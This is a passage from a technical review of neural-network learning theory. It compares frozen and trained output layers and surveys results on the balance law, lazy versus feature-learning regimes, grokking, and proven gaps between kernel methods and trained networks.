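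If training always leads the classifier to a simplex, we can fix it as one from the start. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) tests this with ResNets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the frozen simplex reaches the same accuracy as a trained classifier. With many classes, a simplex is almost the same as a set of perpendicular vectors, which helps explain the earlier results on ImageNet. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) combines a frozen simplex with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and reports a test accuracy of 97.35%, again comparable to a trained classifier.

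Recent work freezes classifiers for other purposes. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) pairs a trained classifier with a frozen simplex to bring the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. *Task Matrices* (2025) studies linear maps that imitate the effect of fine-tuning. Its results on images are nearly the same whether the classifier is trained during fine-tuning or frozen at its random initial values.

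### Language models

Random frozen output vectors have done less well in language models, where the output layer has one vector for each word or word fragment. Hoffer and colleagues froze both the input and the output vectors of a small recurrent model with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words, leaving only 11% of its weights to train. Random perpendicular projections gave poor results. Vectors from word2vec, a method that places related words close together, gave a perplexity of 81.2, against 74.1 for the fully trained model. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and lower is better.) Hoffer and colleagues suggest that the vectors need to reflect similarities between words and the large differences in word frequency.

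The argument from neural collapse is also weaker for text. An image has one correct class, but the choice between similar words depends on context. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) shows that this dependence prevents the hidden vectors for a category of words from collapsing to a point, so the best position of the output layer is not known in advance.

Random vectors can still work with a different training objective. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Target Embeddings for Continuous-Output Neural Machine Translation* (Tokarchuk and Niculae, 2023) trains translation models to predict a word's vector instead of a probability for each word. Fixed random vectors sometimes beat fixed pretrained ones, especially on larger datasets. The vectors are usually fixed for this objective because the model could otherwise reach a perfect score by making them all equal. The comparison therefore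 shows which frozen layer works better, but not how much performance is lost by freezing the layer instead of training it.

In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026), freezing 16-dimensional word vectors at random values raised perplexity from 25.9 to 46.5. This is not a clean test of the output layer, because these vectors define the space in which the model generates text. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, froze only the input vectors, so that experiment is not a clean test either. The best of four models with frozen input vectors, each with about 1.7 billion trained parameters, correctly predicted the last word of a passage 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% when the input vectors were trained.

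Two other experiments from 2026 varied how the output layer was trained. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 31 million parameters whose output layers learned at a quarter, one or four times the normal rate. Raising the rate made what the hidden layers had already learned appear in the output sooner, but it had little effect on the final loss. *Our Own Jev* (2026) compared frozen and trained output vectors for 26 answer letters in a fine-tuned language model and found no measurable gain in accuracy from training them. Each version was trained only once, and scores on the hardest questions varied by more than ten points between runs of similar models. None of these experiments trains a large language model from scratch with a random, frozen output layer, so how much this would hurt performance at that scale remains unknown.

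### Scale, step size and training time

A network with a frozen output layer has to learn features if small changes in its hidden responses cannot bring the output to its target. The committee machine meets this condition because it has few neurons. The network of Ba and colleagues meets it because each neuron's contribution is scaled by 1/m, and the image classifiers meet it because their scores have a moderate bound. The same frozen weights produce the lazy training of Du and colleagues when the scaling factor is 1/√m, the network is wide and the training steps are small.

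Even at the right scale, the step size must suit the width. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) extends the equations of Saad and Solla to networks whose output weights are fixed at 1/m and whose width m and learning rate η vary as powers of the input dimension d. Each example changes a student–teacher overlap by about η/(md). Random fluctuations, including label noise, change the student–student overlaps by about η²/(m²d). The ratio of the second effect to the first is η/m, and how it changes as d grows determines the outcome.

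| η/m as d grows | What the student learns | Examples needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | The teacher, with an error that tends to zero | d × m/η |
| Stays constant | The teacher, up to an error proportional to η and to the label noise | d |
| Grows more slowly than √d | Nothing: its overlaps with the teacher keep their initial values | No number is enough |

In the last row, the hidden weights move a long way, so the network is not lazy, but the movement is noise. A smaller learning rate avoids this but requires more data. With d = 1,000 and m/η = √d, the student needs about 32 times as many examples as it would with a constant m/η.

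Training time also limits which features the network learns. If training stops on the plateau, a three-neuron committee machine has learned only the sum of the teacher's three directions. It needs further training to separate them.

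## What is lost when the output layer cannot move

A network with frozen output weights can fit its data and, at a suitable scale, learn features. Training both layers links the size of each output weight to the length of the matching hidden weight vector, which affects how quickly features form and which solutions training tends to reach. Training the output weights can also delay feature learning or undo it.

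### The balance law

Let f(x) = c Σ_r a_r σ(w_r · x) be a two-layer ReLU network with any constant factor c, and let e_i = y_i − f(x_i) be the error on example i. If gradient flow trains both layers, then

da_r/dt = c Σ_i e_i σ(w_r · x_i),

dw_r/dt = c a_r Σ_i e_i σ′(w_r · x_i) x_i.

The ReLU satisfies σ(z) = σ′(z) z, so taking the inner product of the second equation with w_r gives

w_r · dw_r/dt = c a_r Σ_i e_i σ(w_r · x_i) = a_r da_r/dt.

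The left side is half the rate of change of ‖w_r‖², and the right side is half the rate of change of a_r². Their difference,

δ_r = a_r² − ‖w_r‖²,

therefore stays constant for every neuron, whatever the data, the width or the scale. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, trace this law to *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018). It reflects a symmetry: doubling a_r and halving w_r leaves the network's function unchanged.

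Freezing the output layer breaks the law because a_r² no longer changes to match ‖w_r‖², although the equation for w_r still holds. Suppose a neuron starts with a_r = 1 and ‖w_r‖ = 1 and has to double its contribution to the output. Each factor grows by about 41% if both layers train, but the hidden vector has to double in length if a_r is frozen.

The law also restricts when a_r can change sign. If δ_r is positive, a_r² can never fall below δ_r, so a_r keeps its sign throughout training, just as a frozen weight does. If δ_r is negative, a_r can pass through zero, so a neuron that used to raise the output can start to lower it, which is impossible when the output layer is frozen.

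### Relative size and the speed of feature learning

For given errors, the size of the gradient for w_r is proportional to |a_r|. A short vector turns further than a long one when both move the same distance, so the direction of w_r turns at a speed proportional to |a_r|/‖w_r‖. The three neurons below contribute equally to the initial output if their hidden vectors point the same way, but they turn at very different speeds. Their names come from Kunin and colleagues.

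| Start | a_r | ‖w_r‖ | δ_r | Relative turning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 | 0.01 | about 1 | 100 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Downstream | 0.01 | 1 | about −1 | 0.01 |

The same contrast appears in the tangent kernel, whose hidden-layer part is proportional to a_r² and whose output-layer part is proportional to ‖w_r‖². A strongly upstream network therefore trains almost like one with a frozen output layer, and a strongly downstream network trains almost like a random-feature model. The initialization used by Du and colleagues, with a_r = ±1 and ‖w_r‖² close to d, is far downstream if both layers train, but freezing the output layer turns it into the extreme upstream case.

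Kunin and colleagues solve the dynamics exactly for a single neuron with σ(z) = z, whose output is a w · x. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the target's coefficient vector has length one. From an upstream start, the output weight a hardly changes, so the kernel stays close to a² x · x′ and training is lazy. From a small balanced start, both a and w have to grow, and the kernel grows and changes direction as they do. A downstream neuron first fits the target as well as it can along its initial direction, at a rate of about |δ|, and then turns towards the target at a rate of about 1/|δ|. With δ = −10, the first phase takes a few tenths of a unit of time, while raising the cosine with the target from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 30 units. In linear networks, rapid feature learning therefore requires a balanced start, and freezing the output layer rules this out.

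Balance also affects which solution a linear network with several outputs reaches. Kunin and colleagues show that, for a particular structured initialization, balanced training from small weights favours a coefficient matrix whose singular values have a small sum, which tends to give the matrix low rank. A large imbalance in either direction instead favours a small sum of squared singular values, as in kernel regression, which does not push the matrix towards low rank.

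ReLU networks behave differently because turning a hidden vector also changes which inputs activate the neuron. The kernel can therefore change a lot while a_r and ‖w_r‖ hardly change. Kunin and colleagues repeated Chizat and colleagues' teacher–student experiment, varying the relative size of the layers' initial weights as well as their overall scale. In two dimensions with a small overall scale, upstream students aligned closely with the teacher's directions, while downstream students did not align at all. In 100 dimensions, upstream students with a small overall scale had the lowest test loss. Many activations changed in those runs, although the weights moved little.

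So freezing the output layer need not make ReLU neurons turn more slowly, and can even make them turn faster when their hidden vectors are short. But it does remove a form of self-reinforcing growth. When both layers train, the size of a neuron's contribution, |a_r| ‖w_r‖, grows at a rate proportional to a_r² + ‖w_r‖². In a balanced network this rate is proportional to the contribution itself, so neurons that align early grow exponentially and come to dominate the output. With a frozen a_r, the hidden vector lengthens at a rate that does not depend on how large the contribution already is.

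Kunin and colleagues also shrank the first layer's initial weights in practical networks and trained all the layers. The first-layer filters of image networks came to resemble edge detectors more closely, and networks needed fewer examples to learn an artificial hierarchical task. These results support making the early layers learn faster than the later ones, but they do not test freezing the output layer. The balance law holds exactly only for gradient flow.

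### A trace in the spectrum of the representation

The balance law also predicts how a trained network distributes variance among the directions of its representation. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves a wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs. The input variance along direction k falls as k^(−p), as does the variance of the hidden responses at the start of training. The squared strength of the target along direction k falls as k^(−q).

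Along the kth direction, the product of the two layers' learned weights has to match the target's strength, which is proportional to k^(−q/2). If the output weights start large and hardly move, all of this variation with k has to come from the hidden weights. Their squares then fall as k^(−q), and the variance of the representation falls as k^(−(p+q)). If both layers grow together, each contributes the square root of the target's strength, and the variance falls as k^(−(p+q/2)). For p = q = 1, the hundredth direction ends with 1/10,000 of the first direction's variance when the output weights hardly move, and 1/1,000 when both layers grow together. By the same argument, a frozen output layer would always produce the steeper spectrum once the learned part outweighs the initial one.

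A single network can show both exponents. Nakamuta and Teramae find that when the output weights start much larger than the hidden ones, both layers learn the strongest directions, while mainly the hidden layer learns the weaker ones. During training, the exponent can rise temporarily towards 3p + q because the network learns strong directions first, whereas in the lazy regime it stays at p. Simulations of non-linear networks showed similar changes.

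### Output weights that grow until the network overfits

So far, trainable output weights have mostly looked like an advantage. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe a case in which they eventually do harm. Their network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r · x),

with every hidden vector held at length one and every a_r starting at the same value a_0. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a single-index target g(u · x) plus noise of standard deviation τ. Gradient flow reuses the same n examples throughout. The number of examples per hidden weight, n/(md), stays fixed as the network grows.

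Montanari and Urbani use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the weights with a few equations for their overlaps. The equations are exact for a simplified model in which each example's error is a Gaussian random function of the weights. Simulations of ordinary networks with d = 200 agreed well with the equations. Under mean-field initialisation, where a_0 does not depend on m, training goes through three stages.

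| Time | Output weights | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Change by order 1 | Training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and m | Grow slowly, staying far below √m | The gap between the two errors stays small |
| Order m and later | Reach order √m | Training error falls to zero and test error rises |

In the first stage the hidden vectors turn towards u. If the target has the same form as a neuron's response, they align with u completely, and the test error falls to the minimum possible given the noise. In the last stage their overlap with u shrinks to about 1/√m, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

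The output weights must become this large because small ones cannot fit noise. A theorem of Bartlett limits the average correlation between the network's outputs and n random numbers to a constant times the average |a_r| times √(d/n). With 10,000 neurons, 0.3 examples per hidden weight and a constant of one, this limit is 0.018 when every a_r is 1. To fit noise with τ = 0.3, the output weights would have to average at least 16 in absolute value.

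If the output weights are frozen at order one, the wide network learns the features and never reaches the last stage, but the size of the frozen weights has to suit the target. Suppose the target is exactly one neuron's response, g = σ, and every a_r is frozen at ½. The hidden vectors still align with u, but the network outputs only half the target and leaves a quarter of its variance unexplained. Trained output weights would grow to 1. This shortfall and the protection against overfitting both depend on the fixed length of the hidden vectors. In an ordinary ReLU network, w_r can lengthen to make up for a small frozen a_r, which corrects the output's size but also removes the protection.

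The comparison changes under lazy initialisation, where a_0 = γ√m and the factor in front of the sum is in effect γ/√m. The hidden vectors first move by order 1/√m, which quickly reduces the test error to about that of the best linear predictor, plus a remainder from the random initial network. They then move by order one but perpendicular to u, so they fit the training data without learning the feature. Whether training the output weights matters depends on a threshold for γ, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the part of the labels that no linear predictor can fit, including the noise.

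When γ is above the threshold, the network fits the data before its output weights have changed noticeably, so it makes a negligible difference whether they are fixed or trained. When γ is below the threshold and the output weights are fixed, the training error does not go to zero however long the network trains. If the output weights are trained instead, they grow over a time of order m until γ reaches the threshold, and the training error then goes to zero.

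The fixed-output model remains useful even while the output weights slowly grow. At each moment, the trained network's errors closely match those a network would reach with its output weights frozen at their current size. The hidden vectors adjust much faster than the output weights grow. Montanari and Urbani leave open whether the match becomes exact at large width, but they prove that, under mean-field initialisation and with a bounded activation, the gap between training and test error stays small at any time well below m^(1/4).

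### Delayed generalisation and the gradient through the output layer

In Montanari and Urbani's model, good generalisation comes before overfitting. The order is reversed in "grokking", which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A network that groks fits its training examples early and begins to predict new ones correctly only much later.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, uses the output layer to explain the delay. The network has one output per class, so each a_r is now a list of numbers. First, the output layer fits the labels using the random hidden responses. The gradient it passes back then leads each neuron separately to a feature. Finally, the neurons interact. Those with similar responses push each other apart, and the remaining error directs neurons towards features that are still missing.

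Let Y be the table of labels, with a 1 in the column of each example's class, and Ŷ the table of predictions. Each column of Y has its mean subtracted. The signal that reaches neuron r, with one number per training example, is

g_r = (Y − Ŷ) a_r.

If the output layer is frozen at random values and the initial predictions are near zero, the signal is about Y a_r. It does contain label information, but the random draw of a_r has already decided which classes the neuron should respond to. If the output weights instead start near zero and train, they soon become proportional to Yᵀh_r, where h_r lists the neuron's responses. The signal is then

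g_r ≈ t Y Yᵀ h_r,

where t is the training time. It pushes the neuron to respond more strongly to classes that already produce an above-average response.

Each signal makes the neuron climb a different function. With a frozen output layer, the neuron increases a_r · Yᵀh_r, its correlation with a fixed random mixture of the labels. With a trained one, it increases

E = ½ ‖Yᵀ h_r‖²,

which counts every relation between its responses and the labels. For a network with one output the difference nearly disappears, since both signals are then multiples of the same label vector and differ only in size and sign.

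Even with many outputs, a random signal can be good enough. In Tian's main example, modular addition, the network receives two numbers below M and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by M. If M is odd, σ(z) = z² and the data include all pairs, every maximum of E is a wave of a single frequency. A frozen random a_r would also lead its neuron to a single frequency early in training, the strongest one in a_r. When the output layer is trained, the neuron's starting weights influence which frequency it learns instead.

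The two signals also differ in timing. With a frozen output layer, the whole initial error acts on the hidden weights from the first step. A trained output layer can remove most of that error before the hidden weights have moved far. In one of Tian's experiments, with M = 71, the network had 2,048 neurons and only 2,016 training examples, so random features were enough to fit the labels. The signal to the hidden weights rose, then fell as the output layer fitted the data. The remaining signal was proportional to the weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. The network eventually generalised with a weight decay of 0.0002, but not without weight decay.

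Starting the output layer at exactly zero removes the random part of the early signal. In Tian's experiments, this sped up feature learning, by a factor of ten in some deeper networks.

Yet the delay can also occur without a trainable output layer. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a committee machine with all output weights fixed at 1,

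f(x) = (α/m) Σ_r σ(w_r · x), with σ(z) = z + (ε/2) z²,

on the target ½(β · x)², using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The constant ε sets how strongly the initial tangent kernel represents quadratic functions. That kernel needs about d² examples to learn the target, while a network that learns features needs only about d. With a number of examples in between, the network first reached a low training loss using nearly its initial kernel. Later its hidden weights aligned with β, and the test loss fell.

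Increasing the output scale α lengthened the delay, and decreasing α removed it. Changing α also controlled the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The total size of the weights grew during training, which contradicts explanations that require it to shrink. Kumar and colleagues propose three conditions for grokking: the initial kernel suits the task poorly, the training set is large enough for eventual generalisation but not so large that training and test loss fall together, and training starts out lazy.

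In both accounts, the network fits the data before it learns useful features. The early fit uses the output layer's kernel in Tian's account, but can only use the hidden layer's in the committee machine. Tian suggests that grokking without weight decay may occur because plain gradient descent fits the output layer slowly, which gives the hidden layer time to learn. This cannot explain grokking in the committee machine, which has no output weights to fit. Tian also cites Kumar and colleagues as finding that a larger output scale speeds up grokking, but their experiments show the opposite. A larger scale can strengthen the early signal when the output weights start very small, but it also makes training lazier.

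Lazy fitting followed by slow feature learning is therefore the more general explanation, and Tian's mechanism is one way it can happen. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses the same two phases and says that weight decay can trigger or speed up the second. *Position* (2025) treats the delay as a symptom of poor initialisation and says that making the initial weights smaller relative to the target can avoid it. The relative size of the layers also matters. Kunin and colleagues significantly shortened the delay in a one-layer transformer by shrinking only its input embedding, which holds less than 6% of its weights.

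### Both layers learning a linear target

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, prove that gradient descent on both layers of a very small ReLU network can learn a linear target exactly, outside the lazy regime. They analyse two neurons,

f(x) = v_1 σ(w_1 · x) − v_2 σ(w_2 · x),

with v_1 and v_2 positive at the start, Gaussian inputs and the linear target y = u · x. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the network represents the target exactly when v_1w_1 = u and v_2w_2 = −u.

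The loss also has infinitely many bad stationary points, at v_1w_1 = (c + 1)u and v_2w_2 = cu for any positive c. There the network computes σ(u · x), which is correct for only half of the inputs. A second family, with c below −1, fits the other half. The loss has no direction of negative curvature at these points, so the usual arguments that gradient descent escapes saddle points do not apply. Tinaz and colleagues fix the output weights at 1 and −1 and show that one run from small hidden weights reaches the solution while another from larger ones stops at a saddle, so the difficulty does not come from training the output layer.

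The theorem assumes that both layers start at small random values of equal typical size. The hidden vectors first align with u and −u, then both layers grow, and finally the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Training succeeds with a number of examples proportional to d, except with probability exponentially small in d. Because the layers start approximately balanced, v_r² and ‖w_r‖² remain nearly equal, so each layer contributes a factor of about √‖u‖ to the required product.

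The assumption about signs matters. In experiments with random signs, Tinaz and colleagues found that training got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign. This happens half the time with two neurons, but the chance that all the signs agree falls quickly as neurons are added. The balance law helps explain why training does not correct matching signs. In a balanced network, an output weight cannot reach zero unless its hidden vector does too.

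### How label noise ends lazy training

A trainable output layer can also bring a network out of the lazy regime, because the finite steps of real training slightly break the balance law. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the network f(x) = Σ_r a_r w_r · x. Each step uses one random example and adds fresh noise of +s or −s to its label. The hidden vectors start with length about one and the output weights with size about 1/√m, which is a downstream start.

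A step of size η with error e changes a_r by ηe(w_r · x) and w_r by ηe a_r x. Expanding the squares gives

change in (‖w_r‖² − a_r²) = η²e² (a_r²‖x‖² − (w_r · x)²).

In a wide network a_r is so small that the second term usually dominates. Since η²e²(w_r · x)² is the square of the change in a_r, each update reduces the imbalance by about the square of that change. The output weights stay small, so almost all of the reduction comes from the hidden vectors gradually shrinking.

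With clean labels, the shrinking stops because e tends to zero as the network fits the data. Noisy labels keep e² at about s² or more, so the output weights keep jittering and the hidden vectors keep shrinking. Zhang and colleagues prove that after on the order of √(log m)/(s²η²√m) steps, every hidden vector has moved further than 1/√m, their limit for lazy training. Once both layers are small, the network resembles one with a small initial scale, and its hidden vectors align with the target. The proof for this second phase uses gradient descent without label noise.

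If the output layer is frozen, a_r cannot change, so the negative term in the equation disappears and the jitter no longer shrinks the hidden vectors. To isolate the output layer's role, Zhang and colleagues replaced its training with artificial random jumps between three small values. The hidden vectors still shrank, so the movement of the output weights was enough to shrink them, even when it carried no information about the labels.

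The process is slow. Halving ‖w_r‖² takes roughly 700,000 steps with s = 1, η = 0.001 and 100 neurons. The proof covers only linear networks with very small steps and a small target, but its main prediction also held in a wide convolutional network trained on 64 photographs. The network's losses stayed close to those of the linearised model without label noise, but diverged from them with noise while the first layer's weights shrank. In a larger image network trained on CIFAR-10, randomly changing between 5% and 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Those networks were non-linear and all their layers were trained, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from the output layer.

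## Functions that fixed features cannot learn efficiently

A lazily trained network is a fixed-feature method, like a random-feature model or kernel regression. For several families of target functions, theorists have proved that every such method needs far more neurons or training examples than a network whose hidden weights adapt to the task. These results, known as separations, differ in whether they compare neurons or training examples, and some leave open whether gradient descent can find the better network.

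### Counting directions

Many of the separations rest on a counting argument, which is simplest for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In kernel regression the labels affect only the n coefficients, so the training inputs confine the learned function to a space of at most n dimensions before any label is known. Suppose the target is a wave of frequency k on the sphere, which is a polynomial of degree k with no lower-degree part. The number of independent waves of this frequency is

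B(d, k) ≈ d^k / k! when d is much larger than k.

For d = 100 and k = 4 the exact number is 4,416,225.

The rotations of the target span this B-dimensional space. Averaged over all rotations, an n-dimensional subspace captures a fraction n/B of the target's variance, so the expected error is at least 1 − n/B of that variance for any choice of coefficients. With 100,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the expected error of kernel regression on a degree-4 target is at least 97.7% of the target's variance.

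This average holds for any kernel chosen in advance. A kernel built around the right direction u could learn a function of u · x from few examples, but building it requires knowing u. The tangent kernel of a wide network with Gaussian initial weights treats all directions alike, so no u is easier than the average.

A network can do better only by breaking this symmetry. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) analyses how two-layer networks do so under gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. In the infinite-width kernel limit, the hidden weights remain equally spread over all directions. At finite width, they turn abruptly towards the relevant inputs once the training set exceeds a critical size. Slightly better aligned neurons then receive larger updates. As these neurons reduce the error, the others receive a weaker signal and weight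 decay shrinks them. A theory that omits this self-reinforcing selection greatly overestimates the error. Giving each input coordinate its own adjustable weight variance in the theory removes a penalty of order d, and the predictions then match the measured learning curves.

### Quadratic targets and the number of neurons

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, compare three models with unlimited data, so that only the number of neurons matters. The inputs are Gaussian, the activation is σ(z) = z², and the target is y = b_0 + xᵀBx, where B has no negative eigenvalues. What they call the fully trained network has all its output weights fixed at 1:

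f(x) = Σ_r (w_r · x)² + c.

The comparison is thus also an example of feature learning with a frozen output layer.

Let ρ = m/d, and let τ be the squared sum of B's eigenvalues divided by d times the sum of their squares. As m and d grow in proportion, the errors, as shares of the target's variance, approach

- random features: 1 − τρ/(1 + ρ),
- linearised network: (1 − ρ)² + τρ(1 − ρ) if ρ < 1, and zero otherwise,
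- trained network: the share of the squared eigenvalues that lies outside the m largest.

In their simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues drew the eigenvalues from an exponential distribution, which gives τ = ½. The formulas then give these errors:

| Neurons per dimension, ρ | Random features | Linearised network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
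| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The linearised network can only represent quadratic terms that involve at least one direction covered by its initial hidden vectors. With m = d/2, these vectors cover half of the dimensions, so a quarter of B's entries pair two uncovered directions. Training all the weights turns the hidden vectors towards the leading eigenvectors of B. If B has a single non-zero eigenvalue, one trained neuron is enough, while a linearised network with d/2 neurons still has an error of about 0.25.

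Random features do badly here because their directions do not depend on B. Drawing the hidden vectors with a covariance proportional to B makes the error tend to zero as ρ grows, but this again requires knowing the target.

The gap between the linearised and trained networks closes at m = d, because the initial vectors then cover every direction. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that quadratic targets are the most favourable case for linearisation. According to their 2019 paper *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, a linearised network cannot fit terms of degree three or higher at any fixed ratio of neurons to dimensions.

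### A single ReLU neuron

Too few random features can fail to approximate even a linear target. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) considers the target u · x, where u is a unit vector, and m random linear features w_r · x. If m is at most d/2, then u almost certainly lies far from the span of the w_r, so the squared error is at least ¼.

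The cost becomes exponential when the target is a ReLU neuron, σ(w* · x + b*), with Gaussian inputs, a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of order d⁴ at most. Suppose a weighted sum of m fixed features reaches a mean squared error of 1/50. Yehudai and Shamir prove that

m × (largest coefficient) ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴)

for some constant c, with high probability over the random features. The features can be almost anything chosen without knowledge of the target, including deep random networks and kernel functions centred on the training inputs. They can also be the products of input coordinates and initial activation switches that appear in the convergence proofs for frozen-output networks. For features that depend on x only through a random linear map, every w* of the stated length is hard. For more general features, the theorem guarantees only that some hard w* exists.

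The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same weight vector and different biases to form a wave along that vector. The mean squared correlation between any fixed function and such a wave in a random direction falls exponentially with d, so fixed features with moderate coefficients cannot approximate the wave. If they could approximate every neuron in the sum, they could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they cannot approximate.

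Gradient descent can learn a single ReLU neuron from Gaussian inputs by training another one, although existing proofs usually leave out the bias. Lazy training therefore cannot explain even this simple success. But the theorem applies only to very accurate approximations. In 100 dimensions, the permitted error is about 0.14, while w* · x has a typical size of one million. It does not rule out a rough approximation with a moderate number of features. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that random features can learn polynomials of any fixed degree with a width polynomial in d.

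### Polynomials in a few directions

A lazy network still needs enough examples, even with unlimited width. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) attributes this weakness to the choice of parametrisation rather than to infinite width.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, compare numbers of examples. Their target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions of a Gaussian input. Up to constants and logarithms,

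- a kernel method needs d^p examples,
- their trained network needs d²r + d r^p.

For d = 100, p = 4 and r = 1, these are 100,000,000 and 10,000 + 100 = 10,100, a ratio of nearly 10,000. The true ratio depends on the omitted constants. For example, including the factor 1/4! from the counting argument lowers the kernel's figure to about 4.2 million.

The training procedure is simpler than ordinary practice. It subtracts the best linear fit from the labels, then, as in the work of Ba and colleagues, takes one large step on the hidden weights and refits the output weights. Let M be the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over inputs. The first gradient for a neuron with weights w points approximately along Mw, which lies in the r-dimensional space of relevant directions. This signal has a length of only about 1/√d, and separating it from sampling noise takes about d² examples. The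 new features then vary only within that space, so the number of examples needed to fit the polynomial depends mainly on r^p instead of d^p.

In an experiment with d = 10, half of the target's variance came from a degree-2 term and half from a degree-4 term in the same direction. The trained network learned both, even with 100 neurons. Random features and the linearised network learned only the degree-2 term.

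The advantage shrinks as the number of relevant directions, r, grows. With d = 100 and p = 4, the network's figure is 1.1 million examples for r = 10 and reaches the kernel's 100 million at about r = 32. Using fresh examples for the second stage replaces the d r^p term with r^p, so the two figures become equal only near r = 100. Beyond that, feature learning gives no advantage. An arbitrary degree-4 polynomial in 100 variables has about 4.6 million coefficients, and no method can determine them all from a few thousand examples.

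The theorem also requires M to have rank r, so that every relevant direction affects the average second derivatives. Damian and colleagues use Hermite polynomials to show what happens without this condition. When the input is Gaussian, a Hermite polynomial is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. If the target is a normalised Hermite polynomial of degree p in u · x, its correlation with the same function of v · x is (u · v)^p. For typical directions u and v this is about d^(−p/2), so the wrong directions all fit the target almost equally badly.

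Gradient descent on the square loss learns from correlations between the labels and functions of the input. This implies, heuristically, that it needs at least d^(p/2) examples in any regime, which is a million when d = 100 and p = 6. The argument is heuristic because the underlying theorem allows worst-case errors in the measured correlations, whereas sampling errors are random.

A network can also improve on d^p without learning the relevant directions. *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning* (2020) keeps a layer of random features fixed and trains the second-order term of a network's Taylor expansion on top of them. When p is even, this model learns sums of a few powers (β · x)^p from about d^(p/2) examples. For d = 100 and p = 4, that is 10,000 examples, about as many as Damian and colleagues' network needs. The two requirements differ clearly only at higher degrees.

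### Parities and staircases

When every input coordinate is +1 or −1, the simplest target with hidden structure is a sparse parity, the product of a few unknown coordinates. The counting argument for waves also applies to these products. In 100 dimensions, there are 161,700 products of three different coordinates.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets built from the same three coordinates:

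h_1 = z_1z_2z_3 and h_2 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3.

Any method that fits a linear model on fixed features needs at least order d³ examples to learn each of h_1 and h_2. A two-layer network with mean-field scaling, trained on fresh examples, learns h_2 from order d examples but cannot learn h_1 from so few.

The merged-staircase property describes which targets the network can learn at this rate. A target has the property if its products can be ordered so that each contains at most one coordinate that has not appeared before. The target z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 has the property, while z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 does not. When d is large, a neuron's initial weight on any one coordinate is close to zero. In the second target, if the weights on z_2 and z_3 are both zero, the gradient for each contains the other coordinate as a factor that averages to zero, so neither weight can start to grow.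 In h_2, by contrast, learning each coordinate makes the next term learnable, as in the staircase targets of Dandi and colleagues.

Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary, and sufficient for almost all choices of coefficients. One exception is the target z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_4. Swapping z_1 with z_2 and z_3 with z_4 leaves this target unchanged, and the weights have the same symmetry. The network therefore gives equal strength to z_1z_3 and z_2z_3, although only the first appears in the target.

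A target that takes more than order d examples may still be learnable. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, trained a standard two-layer network on sparse parities, and its test error was four to six orders of magnitude below that of the tangent kernel. When parities can involve any number of the d coordinates, fixed features need a dimension exponential in d to represent them all, as Barzilai (2026) explains in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*. Gaussian elimination learns these parities efficiently, but researchers strongly believe that standard networks trained by gradient descent cannot. A lower bound for kernels is therefore evidence for feature learning only if someone also proves that the network succeeds.

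### Same or different

A network may have to learn a relation between parts of the input rather than a direction. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) train two-layer networks to determine whether two d-dimensional vectors, z and z′, are the same. The training pairs come from a fixed set of L random vectors, called symbols, and the test pairs consist of new symbols.

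Four neurons can come close to solving this task by computing

|v · (z + z′)| − b |v · (z − z′)|

for some vector v and a large constant b. For two identical symbols the second term vanishes and the output is positive. For two different symbols the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan b, or about 94% when b = 10. Almost any v will do, provided that each neuron's weights on the two symbols are equal or exactly opposite.

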